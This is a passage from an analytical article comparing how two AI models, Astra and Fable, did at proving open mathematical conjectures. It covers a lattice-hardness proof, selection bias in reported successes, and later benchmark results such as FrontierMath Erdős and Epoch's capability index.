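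Yuen was also disappointed by the exposition. The manuscript devotes many words to routine definitions and introduces the crucial construction only in its fourth section, as if it were obvious. If people had written it, he would suspect them of trying to hide something. He wrote that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

His complaint about the exposition seems fair. The manuscript's introduction names the new estimate as the main ingredient but defers the proof and doesn't explain how one might think of it. A researcher who wants to extend the theorem has to reconstruct the motivation.

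Yuen's experience with GPT-5.5 suggests that a casual attempt with an earlier model was not enough. It's weak evidence about Fable, a newer model that probably ran in a much more elaborate harness.

A different proof by Fable is quite plausible here. Most of the framework, including the choice of rounds and the sampling techniques, was already public, and the missing step has more than one possible solution. According to OpenAI's narration, Astra first explored a version with complex powers of operators before it switched to the simpler family above. The conjecture requires only some positive rate of decay in each game, so Fable would have solved problem 6 even if its rate was far worse or far better than Astra's.

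### The closest vector problem

A lattice is a regular grid of points. In the plane, two vectors that point in different directions form a basis for a lattice, which contains every point you can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of them. For example, the vectors (2, 0) and (1, 2) give a lattice that contains their sum, (3, 2). Given a basis and a target point, the closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to the target.

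For the target (2.4, 1.2), the nearest point of this lattice is (3, 2), at a distance of exactly 1. A natural method is to write the target in terms of the basis and round the coefficients:

| Basis | Target (2.4, 1.2) in this basis | After rounding | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (1, 2) | 0.9 and 0.6 | 1 and 1, which gives (3, 2) | 1 |
| (7, 2) and (5, 2) | −0.3 and 0.9 | 0 and 1, which gives (5, 2) | about 2.72 |

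Both bases generate the same lattice, but rounding finds the nearest point only with the first, whose vectors are short and closer to perpendicular. A good basis is easy to find in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to find a good enough one in hundreds of dimensions, where there are also far too many nearby points to check them all.

An algorithm with approximation factor *g* may return any lattice point at most *g* times as far from the target as the nearest one. In the example, (5, 2) is acceptable for a factor of 3 but not for a factor of 2. A result on hardness of approximation shows that even these approximate answers are difficult to find.

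Such results usually start from a problem theorists already believe is hard, here 3SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", each with three true-or-false variables or their negations. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set so that every clause is true. As Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains, tens of thousands of problems like this are equivalent, in that either all have fast algorithms or none does. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of these.

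Researchers already knew that the closest vector problem in *n* dimensions is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of about *n* to the power *c*/log log *n*, for some constant *c*. That exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Astra's theorem replaces it with the fixed exponent 1/400. Yuen, a theorist who has followed the problem, was impressed that the proof does not depend on an unproved assumption similar to the Unique Games Conjecture.

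The fixed exponent matters for theory, but the factor is very small. In a million dimensions, *n* to the power 1/400 is about 1.035, so the theorem concerns algorithms that come within 3.5% of the smallest distance. The factor reaches 2 only at 2⁴⁰⁰ dimensions, a number with 121 digits. For any lattice that fits on a computer, the older factor may well be larger, depending on its constant.

### Why this does not make lattice cryptography secure

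Many encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems, including close relatives of the closest vector problem. Astra's theorem falls far short of proving these schemes secure.

One reason is that the usual security arguments for these schemes assume that lattice problems are hard to approximate even within a factor of about *n* or more. An algorithm that achieved a factor of *n* could endanger the schemes without contradicting a theorem about a factor of *n* to the power 1/400. Song's later paper raises the exponent to almost 1/8, but better theorems of this kind are unlikely to close the gap. At factors around the square root of *n*, where the exponent is 1/2, there is a short proof whenever a close lattice point exists and also whenever none does. If the problem were NP-hard at such factors, every unsatisfiable 3SAT formula would have a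 short proof of unsatisfiability, which most theorists think is false.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases, so it implies only that no fast algorithm handles every lattice unless one exists for 3SAT too. Encryption requires randomly generated keys to be hard to break, but the lattices in Astra's proof are highly artificial.

The construction also turns a 3SAT formula of size *N* into an enormous lattice, with up to 40*N*⁴⁰¹ dimensions. For *N* = 2, this limit is already about 10¹²². Theorists count the construction as efficient because the exponent is fixed, but it gives no information about the roughly thousand-dimensional lattices used in cryptography. OpenAI's narration calls the exponents "enormous" and does not claim practical efficiency.

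Nobody has proved that 3SAT is hard. Whether it has a fast algorithm is the P versus NP question, which was still open on 3 December according to Computational Complexity. For years many researchers made the stronger assumption that solving 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted this in October with a somewhat faster algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The algorithm is still too slow to resolve P versus NP, and Astra's theorem remains valid, but the refutation is a good reason not to treat the difficulty of 3SAT as a fact.

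### From a logical formula to a lattice

Astra's proof converts a 3SAT formula into a lattice and a target. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the target has a lattice point nearby. If none does, every lattice point is more than *n* to the power 1/400 times as far away. A program that could tell these two situations apart would decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The conversion has five steps:

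1. **Turn an assignment into a curve.** Give each variable its own position on a line and look for a polynomial that is 1 at the positions of true variables and 0 at those of false ones. If *x* is at position 1 and is true, and *y* is at position 2 and is false, the polynomial is 2 − *t*. The proof does this in a finite number system in which 1 + 1 = 0.
2. **Record the curve as bits.** At every remaining position, use one bit for each possible value. A bit is 1 if the curve has that value there and 0 otherwise. Each clause gets similar tables, one for every way to satisfy it.
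3. **Write down the rules as linear equations.** Each position in the main table must have an odd number of 1s, and the clause tables must add up to the main table modulo 2. Further equations ensure that the recorded values fit together like those of a low-degree polynomial and have the right values at the positions of the variables. All of these are linear in the bits.
4. **Count the 1s.** A satisfying assignment gives a solution with few 1s, because the curve has just one value at each position. Astra proved the converse as well: from any solution with few enough 1s, one can reconstruct a satisfying assignment.
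5. **Turn the count into a distance.** The lattice consists of all lists of whole numbers that satisfy the equations modulo 2 after one replaces the right-hand sides with zeros. The target is any solution of the original equations. The squared distance from the target to the lattice is exactly the smallest number of 1s in a solution.

The equation *x* + *y* + *z* = 1 modulo 2 gives a small example of step 5. The lattice contains all triples of whole numbers with an even sum, and (1, 1, 1) can serve as the target. The nearest lattice points, such as (1, 1, 0), are at distance 1, and the solutions with the fewest 1s, such as (0, 0, 1), have one 1.

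The converse in step 4 is difficult to prove. Modulo 2, extra 1s can cancel one another, so a solution may satisfy all the equations without describing a single curve. Astra showed that if there are few 1s, they must lie on a small number of algebraic curves, and the odd count in step 3 guarantees that at least one of these curves is left over. The clause equations then force such a curve to satisfy every clause. The proof works as long as the number of 1s exceeds the honest count by a factor of at most about *n* to the power 1/200. The distance is the square root of the count, so the exponent for lattices is half as large, or 1/400.

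The exponent 1/400 has no deeper meaning. It follows from the sizes that Astra chose for the tables, and Song's much larger exponent shows that it could be improved considerably. If Fable really used a different argument on problem 7, it probably reached a different exponent, which would make its theorem weaker or stronger than Astra's. OpenAI's narration also describes an earlier construction with ordinary prime numbers and signed counts, which is more complicated but apparently also leads to a complete proof. If Astra found two workable constructions, it is easier to believe that Fable found another.

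## What solving five of the ten can show

If all five of Fable's proofs are valid and Alpöge ran the model as he described, then a model that customers could already use proved five of the theorems OpenAI had presented as the work of its next model. The ten problems were on the list only because Astra had solved them, so the score doesn't show that Astra was barely better than Fable, as some readers concluded, or that Fable is half as good as Astra.

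### What the conditions rule out

Alpöge's conditions rule out the simplest explanations for Fable's success, a web search and hints from the operator. Fable also can't have learnt the proofs in training, because Anthropic released it almost two months before OpenAI published them.

No precaution could remove the influence of the news that the problems were solvable. At the end of July, someone with a day of computer time had no reason to choose the permanent over hundreds of other problems. By 2 August, the news gave them a very good reason to choose it and to keep going after the first failures. Fable may or may not have been given this information. A prompt could include a sentence like "this problem has a solution" and still be generic, because the sentence fits all ten problems. Price and Barreto's experience with GPT-5.2 suggests that such a sentence might help.

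Alpöge also had to state each problem somehow. The table shows what a solver could learn from the one-line descriptions in OpenAI's announcement.

| Problem | Information in the announcement | Likely value to a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Connes's rigidity conjecture | The conjecture is false | High, because Connes expected it to be true |
| 5. The permanent | Better bounds exist, and the one for formulas is of order *n*⁴/log *n* | Fairly high, as a target in an open-ended problem |
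| 6. Quantum parallel repetition | The decay is exponential for all two-player games | Low, because researchers were already trying to prove this |
| 7. Closest vector problem | The hardness factor can be a fixed power of *n* | Moderate, again as a target |
| 8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The maximum volume is settled in every dimension | Low, because Ehrhart had already proposed the value |

Alpöge has not published the wording of his prompt for Connes's conjecture, so it is unclear whether he asked Fable to "prove or disprove" it or only to disprove it. Asking only for a disproof would have given Fable the direction and spared it a long search for a proof that doesn't exist.

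An operator who already has a correct proof can also help the model without telling it anything. Suppose Fable writes twenty plausible attempts at Ehrhart's conjecture, and only one is right. Someone with OpenAI's manuscript can look for the attempt that reaches the same intermediate results and stop the run there. Alpöge had evidently read at least some of OpenAI's proofs, because he compared the arguments. There is no sign that he used them to choose among Fable's attempts, but OpenAI's staff had no correct proofs to check against when Astra was working.

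The number of attempts is also unknown. A model that solves a typical problem in 7% of attempts will solve about half of a list if it gets ten attempts at each problem (1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52). A model that solved five of ten could therefore be one that usually needs one or two tries, or one that needs more than a dozen. The same uncertainty applies to Astra.

### The case against OpenAI's evidence

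Marcus drew the sceptical conclusion most forcefully. He complained on X that OpenAI had no control group, which would have been an older model working on the same problems with the same instructions and budget. At OpenAI's figure of $2,000, a matching run with Sol would have been cheap. Astra's success would look like a real jump in ability if Sol had failed on all ten problems, but less so if Sol had solved half.

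Alpöge in effect supplied the missing control a day later, using a competitor's model. Before the announcement, the closest thing to a control was Yuen's casual and mostly unsuccessful attempt at problem 6 with the older GPT-5.5.

As a control, OpenAI would have needed to run Sol on the problems that Astra failed to solve as well as the ten it solved, since Sol might have solved some that Astra did not.

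Marcus's other main complaint was about the failures that OpenAI didn't count. *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* quotes an email from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus's frequent co-author, about how much the missing number matters. Davis wrote that ten successes on ten conjectures chosen at random would be amazing, but he thought it very unlikely that this was what had happened. Ten successes on fifty carefully chosen problems would still be amazing, though clearly less so. If OpenAI had tried every open Erdős problem and ten thousand others, the failures would be important evidence about Astra's limits. Davis also doubted that the $2,000 meant much, because he expected the salaries of the people involved to come to at least $20,000 and perhaps more than $200,000.

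Nobody outside OpenAI knows which case is closest. A comment in the newsletter Understanding AI contains a guess, based on admittedly poor evidence, that Astra solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. At those rates, OpenAI would have had to try 200 to 1,000 problems to solve ten. If each failed search cost as much as the average successful one, about $200, the tokens for the whole project would have cost $40,000 to $200,000. Failed searches probably cost more, because they continue until someone stops them. Still, the upper figure works out to $20,000 per result, which would be modest for problems of this kind.

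Alpöge's posts led Marcus to also suggest that OpenAI's real advance may have been finding out which open problems suit a method of searching for proofs and checking them. On this view, many systems may be able to solve those problems once somebody has identified them, and the decisive idea may have been a person's decision to look for them. Senén Barro made the compatible observation in Il Foglio that current systems seem to do best when the problem is well defined and the pieces of a solution already exist in the literature.

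Marcus concluded that Astra might be only an incremental improvement. He saw some support for this in a report that OpenAI had not decided whether to call it GPT-6 or GPT-5.7, but a name is a marketing decision, so it is weak evidence either way. The mathematician Elliot Glazer had better grounds for a similar view. He suspected that the ten results came from a concerted effort to get the most out of the model, and that Sol could have produced some of them.

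### What can be said in Astra's defence

Fable's success is evidence about Fable. It doesn't make Astra's ten theorems any less difficult, so it gives readers no reason to admire them less. This is a good answer to anyone who says that Astra's results were unimpressive, but Marcus didn't say that. He was arguing about the size of the step from existing models to Astra, and that step is smaller if those models are better than people thought.

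Another defence is that Astra did something harder, because it solved the problems before anyone knew they could be solved. Finding solvable problems is valuable. If one famous problem in twenty is within reach, someone starting from scratch needs about twenty searches per solution, while someone who starts with OpenAI's list and succeeds half the time needs about two.

It is less clear that this was Astra's ability. OpenAI's staff chose which problems to try and learned from the model's attempts which ones were solvable. Fable might have produced a similar list if Anthropic had given it the same problems in July. It had already found the Jacobian counterexample without any news that one existed, though Mathew had suggested the problem.

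The answer depends partly on how many mathematicians had already tried these problems with Fable, which nobody recorded. If fifty had tried it on Connes's conjecture in July and made no progress, Astra's success would be strong evidence of a better model. The conjecture was part of the overhang if nobody had tried. Zhou's guided work with Sol shows that at least one person was making progress on the conjecture.

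### The comparison with software flaws

A defence of Astra from the same week compares it to Mythos. According to the defence, Mythos can search a large program and find security flaws nobody suspected, while weaker models find them only after someone points to the right code. By this analogy, Astra would have the same ability in mathematics, and Fable would be a weaker model that needed directions.

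There is good evidence that telling a model where to look makes a great difference in finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports giving eight small, cheap models the function containing one of the best-known flaws Mythos had found. All eight spotted it, but only one model worked out the full explanation of a subtler flaw. Fort works for AISLE, which sells a competing security product, but he states that the experiment did not test whether the models could search a whole program.

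*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, an essay by a former security tester, describes a harder test by the company Semgrep. Semgrep gave several models, including leading ones, the files containing the same two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw. Most still failed when Semgrep told them which function to examine.

Fable's task was much closer to Semgrep's test than to Fort's. The name of a conjecture indicates where the difficulty is, but not which argument will work. To match Fort's experiment, Alpöge would have had to give Fable the key step of each proof and ask whether it was useful. He says he gave no such hints. If the comparison holds, Fable's five successes put it nearer to Mythos, with which it shares an underlying model, than to the weaker models.

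Knowing where to look also helps less in mathematics than in software. A large program may have hundreds of thousands of files, and models raise many false alarms. When Fort later gave six models a repaired version of the first function, only one consistently identified the flaw as fixed. There are far fewer famous open problems, and Lean can reject a false proof automatically. A company that doesn't know where to look can try hundreds of problems and keep the proofs that Lean accepts. The extra attempts cost money, but probably not enough to matter to OpenAI or Anthropic.

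Even the claim about Mythos is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was in practice at finding them, which is the ability the comparison relies on.

### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose two models, A and B, each have a 50% chance of solving any of twenty problems, independently of each other. A solves ten, and its developer publishes those ten. B then tries the published problems and solves five. B looks half as good as A, although the two are equally strong. B would also have solved about five of the ten problems that A failed to solve, but it never tried them.

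Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two success rates, is misleading here because it assumes that A could have failed on some of the ten problems, and A's score was perfect by construction. The test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03 for ten out of ten against five out of ten, which many researchers would call a significant difference.

A model that solves five of the ten could even be the better model. In the table, B always solves half of the problems it tries, and the only thing that changes is how many problems A had to try to get its ten successes.

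| Problems A tried | A solved | B would have solved | B solves from A's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

B is much weaker than A in the first row and twice as successful in the last. So the failures OpenAI left out matter for comparing Astra with Fable as well as for judging Astra itself. Without them, we can't tell which of these rows Alpöge's result belongs in.

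The example assumes that success is mostly luck. Suppose instead that each model has a 90% chance of solving any one of ten easier problems and a 10% chance of solving any one of the other ten. A's list would then contain about nine easier problems and one harder one. An equally strong B would solve about eight of those, so a score of five would suggest that B is weaker.

Real models seem to be somewhere in between. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports repeated attempts by Astra at five open problems that it solved at least once. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem, all four at another, two of four at a third, and one of three at each of the other two. At those rates, Astra would solve about three of the five if it tried each once more. That is probably an overestimate, because the rates include the successes that qualified the problems for inclusion. With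 one attempt at each of ten problems with the same average rate, Astra itself would solve five or fewer about 29% of the time.

These were different problems, and the budgets and set-ups varied, so the figure is only a rough guide to the August list. But it is a good reason not to read much into a single failure. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) suggests that a later model's failure on a problem an earlier one solved is presumably evidence that the later model is weaker. That evidence is slight, though, because Astra often fails to repeat its own solutions.

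The example also works with a very low success rate. If we add 180 problems that neither model can solve, A's rate falls from 50% to 5%, the top of the range guessed in Understanding AI, and B still solves five of A's ten. If Astra's true rate was anywhere near that low, Fable's success on half the list would mean that the two models are good at many of the same problems. This fits Marcus's suggestion that some problems suit the current method but most do not.

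Ten problems are also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for five successes runs from about 19% to 81%. A model that solved 19% of problems like these would get five or more out of ten only about one time in forty, and one that solved 81% would get five or fewer just as rarely. The interval accounts only for chance in a small sample, not for extra attempts, information that reached the model, or the list being drawn from Astra's successes.

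### The missing reverse test

The obvious complement would be to give Astra a list of problems that Fable had solved first. If both lists came from the same pool of problems, the two scores together would show which model solves more of the pool. The problems that both can solve are the same problems whichever list one starts from. If they make up half of Astra's successes and a share *s* of Fable's, then Fable solves 0.5/*s* times as many problems as Astra:

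- If Astra solved all of Fable's list (*s* = 1), Fable would solve half as many problems as Astra.
- If Astra solved half of it, the models would be equal.
- If Astra solved a quarter of it, Fable would solve twice as many.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. It would have been hard to arrange in early August, because Fable had only one comparably famous first solution, the Jacobian counterexample, to set against a list of ten. That counterexample had also been public since 19 July, and knowing that one exists in three dimensions is a substantial hint. The zeta function theorem would not have helped, because it came from another version of Claude.

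The two lists would also have come from different pools. OpenAI chose problems from eight fields by a method it has not described, whereas Mathew happened to suggest the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. A reverse test would have been a useful check on the claim that Astra was far ahead, but a test on a new list that neither company had chosen would have been better.

### Five weaknesses in the evidence

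Some of these problems affect most claims about AI and mathematics. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture he gave a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) complains that most of the evidence does not come from controlled conditions. Developers announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the computing used, the amount of human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom group Tao's complaints under four headings and add a fifth, the lack of systematic comparisons between models.

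| Weakness | OpenAI on Astra's ten | Alpöge on Fable's five |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | Serious: a selection of successes from an unknown number of attempts | Milder: a list of ten that someone else had fixed, but no outcome for the other five |
| Costs | Partly addressed: about $2,000 for the successful searches | Not addressed: only the elapsed time |
| Human help | Unclear: OpenAI credits Astra with the arguments but gives no prompts | Better described: a generic prompt and no help, but no logs to confirm it |
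| Contamination | Moderate: no known complete solutions, but important ingredients in earlier papers | Greater: the same earlier papers, and complete solutions online |
| Comparison between models | None | Partial: the same problems, but in one direction and under unknown differences in conditions |

Alpöge does somewhat better on this scale, mainly because he didn't choose the problems and made a comparison at all. OpenAI gets no credit here for its Lean files, because Tao's complaint is about what such results show about a model's ability.

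Contamination is the hardest item to score. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from repeating a known solution to combining known methods in a new way, which can be good research. Several of Astra's results, including the proof about non-sofic groups, are closer to the second end. For sphere packing, Il Foglio reports that a co-author of a 2016 paper complained that a key step was already in that paper. Fable could draw on much the same literature, so if both models solved a problem because the ingredients were already in it, their shared success reflects the state of the literature as much as the models' ability.

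Adamczewski and Bloom propose avoiding contamination by using open problems, which have no complete solution to copy. Alpöge couldn't do that, since his five problems were no longer open by 2 August. But a fair test does not require open problems. Tao's example of better evidence is First Proof, where contributors supply research problems they have already solved but have never put the solutions online. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten such problems, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of them. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

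Everyone involved in First Proof knows the problems are solvable, just as Alpöge did. The important difference is that none of the competing models determined which problems were on the list. In its coverage of Astra, eWeek asked for a similar test, using a set of open problems fixed in advance and counting every failure. Epoch AI published such a set on 1 September and ran both Astra and Fable on it.

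## How Astra and Fable compared in later tests

When Epoch AI ran its test, people disagreed about how large an advance Astra was. Elliot Glazer, lead author of the 2024 paper that introduced Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, thought in August that Astra was not a step change from Sol. At the September launch, OpenAI called Astra "a major advance for scientific discovery, mathematics, and health" and added two theorems about prime numbers. One, which Astra helped to prove, is that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The previous record was 240.

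Two more theorems can't settle the matter, because they are again successes reported without the number of failures. Scores on fixed sets of problems are more useful.

### FrontierMath before and after Astra

FrontierMath consists of difficult problems with known answers, so a computer can mark a model's work. Tier 4 is the hardest level. Shortly before Sol came out, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 had scored 87% on tiers 1 to 3 in Epoch's tests, and 88% on tier 4, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. Epoch ran all the models with the same software and at maximum reasoning effort. Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had scored below 10% on tier 4 at the start of the year.

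So Fable was a good choice for Alpöge's August runs and a reasonably strong baseline. The launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists newer scores, each of which is a model's best result across all effort settings.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath tier 4 (version 2) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% |
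| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | Not given | 65.0% | 63.8% |

The tier 4 percentages are consistent with a set of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40, each version of Fable solved 36, and Sol solved about 34. If Fable and Sol also failed the one problem that Astra missed, Astra solved four problems that Fable didn't and about six that Sol didn't. If two models were equally strong and differed on four problems, one of them would solve all four about one time in eight. With six problems, the chance is about one in 32. This is fairly good evidence that Astra was better than Sol at such problems, and weak evidence that it was better than Fable.

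The results in the other rows are mixed. Astra's score on Terminal-Bench Science was almost three times Sol's, but Fable 5.1 had shown a similar gain over Fable 5 two days before Astra's launch. Both versions of Fable scored higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions.

FrontierMath could hardly measure further progress. By 22 September Astra had solved the last tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

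### FrontierMath Erdős

For the new test, Thomas Bloom went through the 652 open problems on his Erdős website and picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom used 65 problems, which became 68 conjectures in Lean because one problem has two parts and another has three possible answers.

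Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove either the conjecture or its negation, without being told which was true. The model had no internet access, but it could use Lean, mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. It could also delegate work to subagents. A solution counted only if the checker Comparator accepted a complete proof of exactly the prescribed statement.

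A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's older models, GPT-5.5 and Sol, solved none, as did Anthropic's Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

One of Astra's two successes was problem 126, which concerns the number of primes that divide at least one of the pairwise sums of *n* different whole numbers. For 1, 3 and 5, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, so the primes are 2 and 3. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the count grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it is at least a fixed multiple of √*n*. For a million numbers, √*n* is 1,000 and log *n* is about 14.

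The other was problem 74, about colouring the points of a network so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if two colours were enough for each of its finite parts after deleting a few links. The number of links one may delete can grow as slowly as one likes with the size of the part. Astra disproved this by showing that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough for the whole network. The proof deletes links in stages to destroy longer and longer odd loops, until two colours suffice. It then puts the links back stage by stage, controlling where the third colour appears.

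Epoch also made many other attempts with Astra, often with more money or a different set-up. These produced three more solutions but are not part of the 3% score.

| Problem | Conjecture | Outcome | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of *n* positive whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | False | $405 |
| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colours although two are almost enough for every finite part | False | $47 |
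| 126 | The number of primes dividing the pairwise sums grows faster than log *n* | True | $154 |
| 548 | A network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree with *k* points, if *n* is at least *k* | True | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction *α* from 1 up to but not including 2, there is a two-colourable pattern that a network of *n* points can avoid only up to about *n* to the power *α* links | True | $617 |

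Problem 1 is probably the oldest open Erdős problem. Erdős posed it in 1931, at 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 all have different sums, but so do the subsets of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest member could be smaller than in the powers of two by at most some constant factor. Astra proved that the factor can be as large as one likes if the set is big enough.

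### How much the two-to-nothing score shows

Astra had disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run. Epoch did not yet know Astra's prices, so it calculated the model's costs at Sol's rates. Astra's actual rates were about twice as high, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the solution because it had actually cost $405.

That correction is the right one for anyone who wants to know what $300 buys. Before it was applied, though, Astra and Sol had roughly equal token budgets, and on that basis Astra won three to nothing. The correction is also imperfect, because the budget display showed Astra about $140 remaining when it had actually spent $300. With an accurate display, Astra might have organised its work differently.

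Two successes against none is very weak evidence by itself, because if two equally strong models differ on only two problems, the same model will solve both half the time. The repeated attempts are much more informative. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at these two problems, and each success cost less than $300. The two versions of Fable made four attempts in total and failed every time. If Fable had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, that would happen about one time in 16.

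The selection effect applies here too, since these two problems stand out only because Astra solved them. But even if we exclude one success on each problem to correct for this, Astra succeeded in all eight remaining attempts. The difference between the models looks real, at least on these two problems.

The benchmark also contains a rough repeat of Alpöge's experiment. Fable 5 had one attempt at each of the five problems that Astra eventually solved, and it solved none. By Alpöge's account, it had solved five of the ten in August. A model with a 50% chance on each problem would fail all five only about 3% of the time. Fable probably had better conditions in August. Alpöge did not state a limit on money or attempts, he apparently did not require Lean proofs, and everyone knew that the problems had solutions. Astra solved only two of those five problems under Epoch's limits.

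Glazer's doubts about a step change therefore seem too strong for mathematics. Sol may well have been able to produce some of the August results, as he suspected, but it made no progress on Epoch's list with as many tokens as Astra. The costs of the extra attempts do support his view that the ten results took a concerted effort.

### Why Astra could solve ten famous problems and then score 3%

OpenAI listed only problems that Astra had solved, while Bloom chose only problems that were still unsolved, which excluded Astra's best work by design. Bloom regards three earlier AI solutions as a watershed: the unit-distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183 on his website. Problem 146 belongs to number 10 of OpenAI's ten, and problem 183 to number 9. If Bloom had chosen his problems in July, he would probably have included both, and Astra would have had four successes out of 70.

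Bloom was also looking for the hardest remaining problems. An earlier proof-search system by George Tsoukalas and colleagues resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements, or 2.5%, but those statements were included only because someone had already translated them into Lean. Many were variants or parts of a larger problem. Astra's 3% on Bloom's selection is therefore a considerably better result than the similar percentages suggest.

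Another difference is that Epoch fixed each theorem in advance. Four of OpenAI's ten results, including those on the permanent and the closest vector problem, improve a bound without fully settling the question. They would get no credit on a list that required complete answers. Astra got credit for problem 126 because Erdős had asked only for growth faster than log *n*. The true rate could still be anywhere between √*n* and *n*/log *n*.

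The budget also mattered. Astra's two official successes cost $218 and $247, close to the $300 limit, and no successful attempt at the other three problems cost less than $363. Problems 548 and 571 were each solved in only one of three attempts. A developer that spends more and tries again can solve problems that a single $300 attempt misses.

The extra attempts also show that the price of a successful run can be misleading. The cheapest successful runs on the five problems cost $1,586 in total. At Sol's prices that would be roughly $800 to $880, or about $170 per problem, close to the average of $200 in OpenAI's August announcement. But Epoch's attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. Most of that money was spent on failures, including 172 completed attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved.

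Epoch could truthfully have announced that Astra had solved five important open problems, one of them 95 years old, with less than $900 worth of tokens at Sol's prices. Readers would not have known that the model had failed on 63 other conjectures. If the ratio of total spending to spending on successful attempts was the same in OpenAI's August search, its $2,000 would correspond to a total of about $280,000. The real total could be much lower, since OpenAI could choose easier problems than Bloom did, but it was very plausibly still far more than $2,000.

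### What the Lean requirement may hide

A model can find a correct proof and still score zero on FrontierMath Erdős because it cannot put the proof into Lean. A mathematician can cite a standard theorem in one line, but if Mathlib doesn't contain the theorem, the model has to prove it from what the library does contain, which can cost more than the new argument. For a proof like the one for Ehrhart's conjecture, which depends on Berndtsson's theorem about Bergman kernels, this could use up the $300. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore think the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

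Epoch's $300 had to pay for both the discovery and the translation, whereas OpenAI's $2,000 probably covered only the discovery.

Astra's solutions fit this explanation. The proofs for problems 74 and 126 are elementary, and the one for problem 548 is surprisingly short. Bloom considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and the cheapest success on that problem cost more than the cheapest success on any of the others. But short proofs may be easier to find anyway, so the pattern doesn't show how much the Lean requirement lowered the score.

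It could also distort the comparison between models. If Fable found the idea for problem 126 but got stuck in Lean, it received the same zero as a model with no useful idea. The benchmark tests whether models can both find and formalise proofs, while Alpöge's claim was about finding them.

### Epoch's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Before Astra's release, Epoch AI put Fable 5 at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and Sol at 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4). These intervals overlap too much to rank either model above the other on this index.

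Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that after the September releases, Astra scored 166, Fable 5.1 scored 164 and Sol scored 162. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra's four-point lead over Sol corresponds to about three and a half months of progress. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after Sol, so by this measure it was a somewhat larger step than usual.

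In November, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave GPT-6 Astra a higher score of 169. That would put it about seven points above Sol, or half a year of progress. The figures most likely differ because Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive.

Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a new record, but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The general index of another testing firm, Artificial Analysis (2026), initially put Astra at 61, level with Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. Astra's advantage was thus mainly in mathematics, the subject of the August dispute. But the mathematics score is not fully independent evidence, because it probably includes FrontierMath.

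### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* gave it 174 on the overall index, five points above its score for GPT-6 Astra, so any overall lead Astra had in September lasted about ten weeks. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later that month.

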